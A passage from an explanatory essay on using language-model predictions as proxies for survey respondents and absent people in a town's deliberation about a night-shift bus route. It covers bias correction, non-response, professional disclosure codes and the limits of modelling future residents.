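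In practice the gains are about that size or smaller. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, along with census data on more than three million people. When they estimated averages, using statistical models trained on earlier survey answers was like adding about 7 to 12% more respondents. Using the best language models was like adding less than 3%, which for the town would be like recruiting three more workers.

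Language models may do relatively better on new questions, where there are no earlier answers to train on. In a test on how people rate their own health, Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5 mini predicted answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people, and better than one trained on 100. Most questions about a town's buses also have no earlier answers.

The human sample can be fairly small if the only aim is to remove bias. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide scarce human answers between training a model and correcting it. The 2025 version of the paper reports that 100 answers were enough to bring estimates for a population and its subgroups to within 5% bias. A town with several questions also has to decide how many people should answer each one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation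 in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to decide this before the survey begins.

None of this can correct a proxy for people whom nobody has asked. Without the 120 real answers, the second term can't be calculated, which leaves only the uncorrected 49%.

### The workers who said no

Adding 5 points for everybody assumes the proxy is as wrong about the absent workers as about those who came. Wei and Zhu state that the method does not itself correct for a survey that misses certain people. This limitation matters for AI proxies because their purpose is to represent people who don't turn up.

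In the invented town, 360 of the 600 invited workers said no. Many of them may have second jobs or small children, or live close enough to walk home. If 40% of the night shift would accept such an invitation and end at 52% on the warehouse route, as the deliberators did, and the other 60% would end at 44%, the true figure for the whole night shift is about 47%. The uncorrected proxy's estimate of 49% is then 2 points too high and the corrected estimate of 54% is 7 points too high, so in this case the correction makes the estimate less accurate.

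Random assignment does not help with this, because both the deliberators and the survey-only group consist of people who agreed to take part. It only makes those two groups comparable with each other. If the town assumes nothing about those who refused, it knows only that support after deliberation would be around 52% among the 40% of the night shift who agreed. Support across the whole night shift could be anywhere from 21% to 81%, before accounting for sampling error.

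The best remedy is to get more of them to come. The town can pay a full shift's wages, provide childcare and hold the session when night workers are awake. It can also phone 60 randomly chosen workers who refused and ask them the five questions, which takes a few minutes. If their current opinions resemble those of the workers who accepted, that is mildly reassuring, though they might still respond differently to a day of discussion. If 28% of them support the warehouse route, compared with 40% of those who accepted, the town knows that the workers who accepted don't represent those who refused.

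Weighting can correct for differences the town has measured. If too few warehouse staff came, each of those who did can count for more. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines weighting with a model's predictions and gives a valid result if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right. Neither will be right if the two groups differ in something the rosters don't record, such as having a lift home.

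### What the professional codes require

Pollsters and market researchers have begun to write rules for synthetic respondents. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, AI-generated responses are not research participants, and researchers should not call the data a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers have to report how many humans answered, how they generated any AI responses, and at which steps people checked the AI's work. They also have to correct any error that could affect how people interpret a published result, in a forum as similar as possible to the original one.

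Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, especially when they replace people altogether. They also suspect that the models are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, the same ones an organiser is tempted to replace with a proxy. They advise against reporting the number of synthetic respondents. A forecast for 2,000 worker profiles looks like a survey with a margin of error of 2 points, but the profiles all come from one model and share its mistakes.

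The International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR publish a joint international code (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) that covers both the people who commission research and those who do it. Researchers must tell a client when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how much human oversight there was. Researcher and client share responsibility for making sure that published findings are not selected misleadingly. The town's council is the client here, so it could not publish the skill score and leave out the app.

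A notice that met these rules might read: "A language model predicted what 2,000 night-shift workers would conclude. We checked its predictions against the views of 120 workers who deliberated and 120 who did not. The predictions failed two of our four tests and got the direction of opinion on app booking wrong."

The town cannot tell from the codes whether its proxy is good enough, because neither contains a pass mark. The AAPOR task force deliberately left the choice of validation method to researchers. Both codes are about research, so they offer little guidance on a proxy that votes. A council could follow every disclosure rule and still cast ballots for people who never agreed to this.

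### People nobody can poll

Some absent people cannot take part in any audit. A loan for new buses might run until 2060, and some of the workers who will help repay it are not yet born. They have no opinions to survey, and nobody can invite them to a Saturday session or send them a record to correct.

An organiser should first check that the group really is out of reach. Agency cleaners who appear on no roster are hard to find, but a union or a shift supervisor can usually find some. People who have refused to take part are a different case. If the night shift is boycotting the assembly, a proxy that speaks for it overrides the one opinion its workers have clearly expressed.

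For groups that cannot answer, some researchers propose relying on a model's record with groups that can. People have applied this reasoning to the past, the future and hard-to-reach populations, but Hullman and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing, because a model can be accurate overall and still make errors that correlate with what is being studied. They cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A proxy that passed every test on today's night shift could still be wrong about the night shift of 2060 in ways that no test on living people would reveal.

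It is also unclear what the right answer would be for future generations. Considered views belong to particular people, and who lives in the town in 2060 depends partly on what it builds now. If it runs buses to the warehouses, more warehouse workers may settle there and bring up children who take the route for granted. A figure such as "58% of future residents support the extension" therefore doesn't describe the views of any definite group of people. Agreement among ten models on 58% would not help, since they have learned from much the same text.

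A proxy can offer arguments about people's interests, with the assumptions stated. For example, the assembly can check the claim "If the loan runs until 2060, people who had no say in it will be repaying it" against the loan agreement. Residents of Yahaba, in northern Japan, have held planning discussions in which some of them played townspeople living in 2060. Everyone present knew that these were neighbours using their imagination. A model's contribution needs an equally plain label, such as "arguments written by a language model about people who will live here in 2060".

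Researchers could at least test how well models forecast opinion across decades. They could train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what people would think in 2020, and compare its forecasts with surveys from 2020. The cutoff is necessary because an ordinary model's training data already includes text about 2020. A poor result would be a strong reason to distrust any figure for 2060. A good result would cover only one period of history, and researchers still couldn't check the forecasts for 2060 until they could survey people living then.
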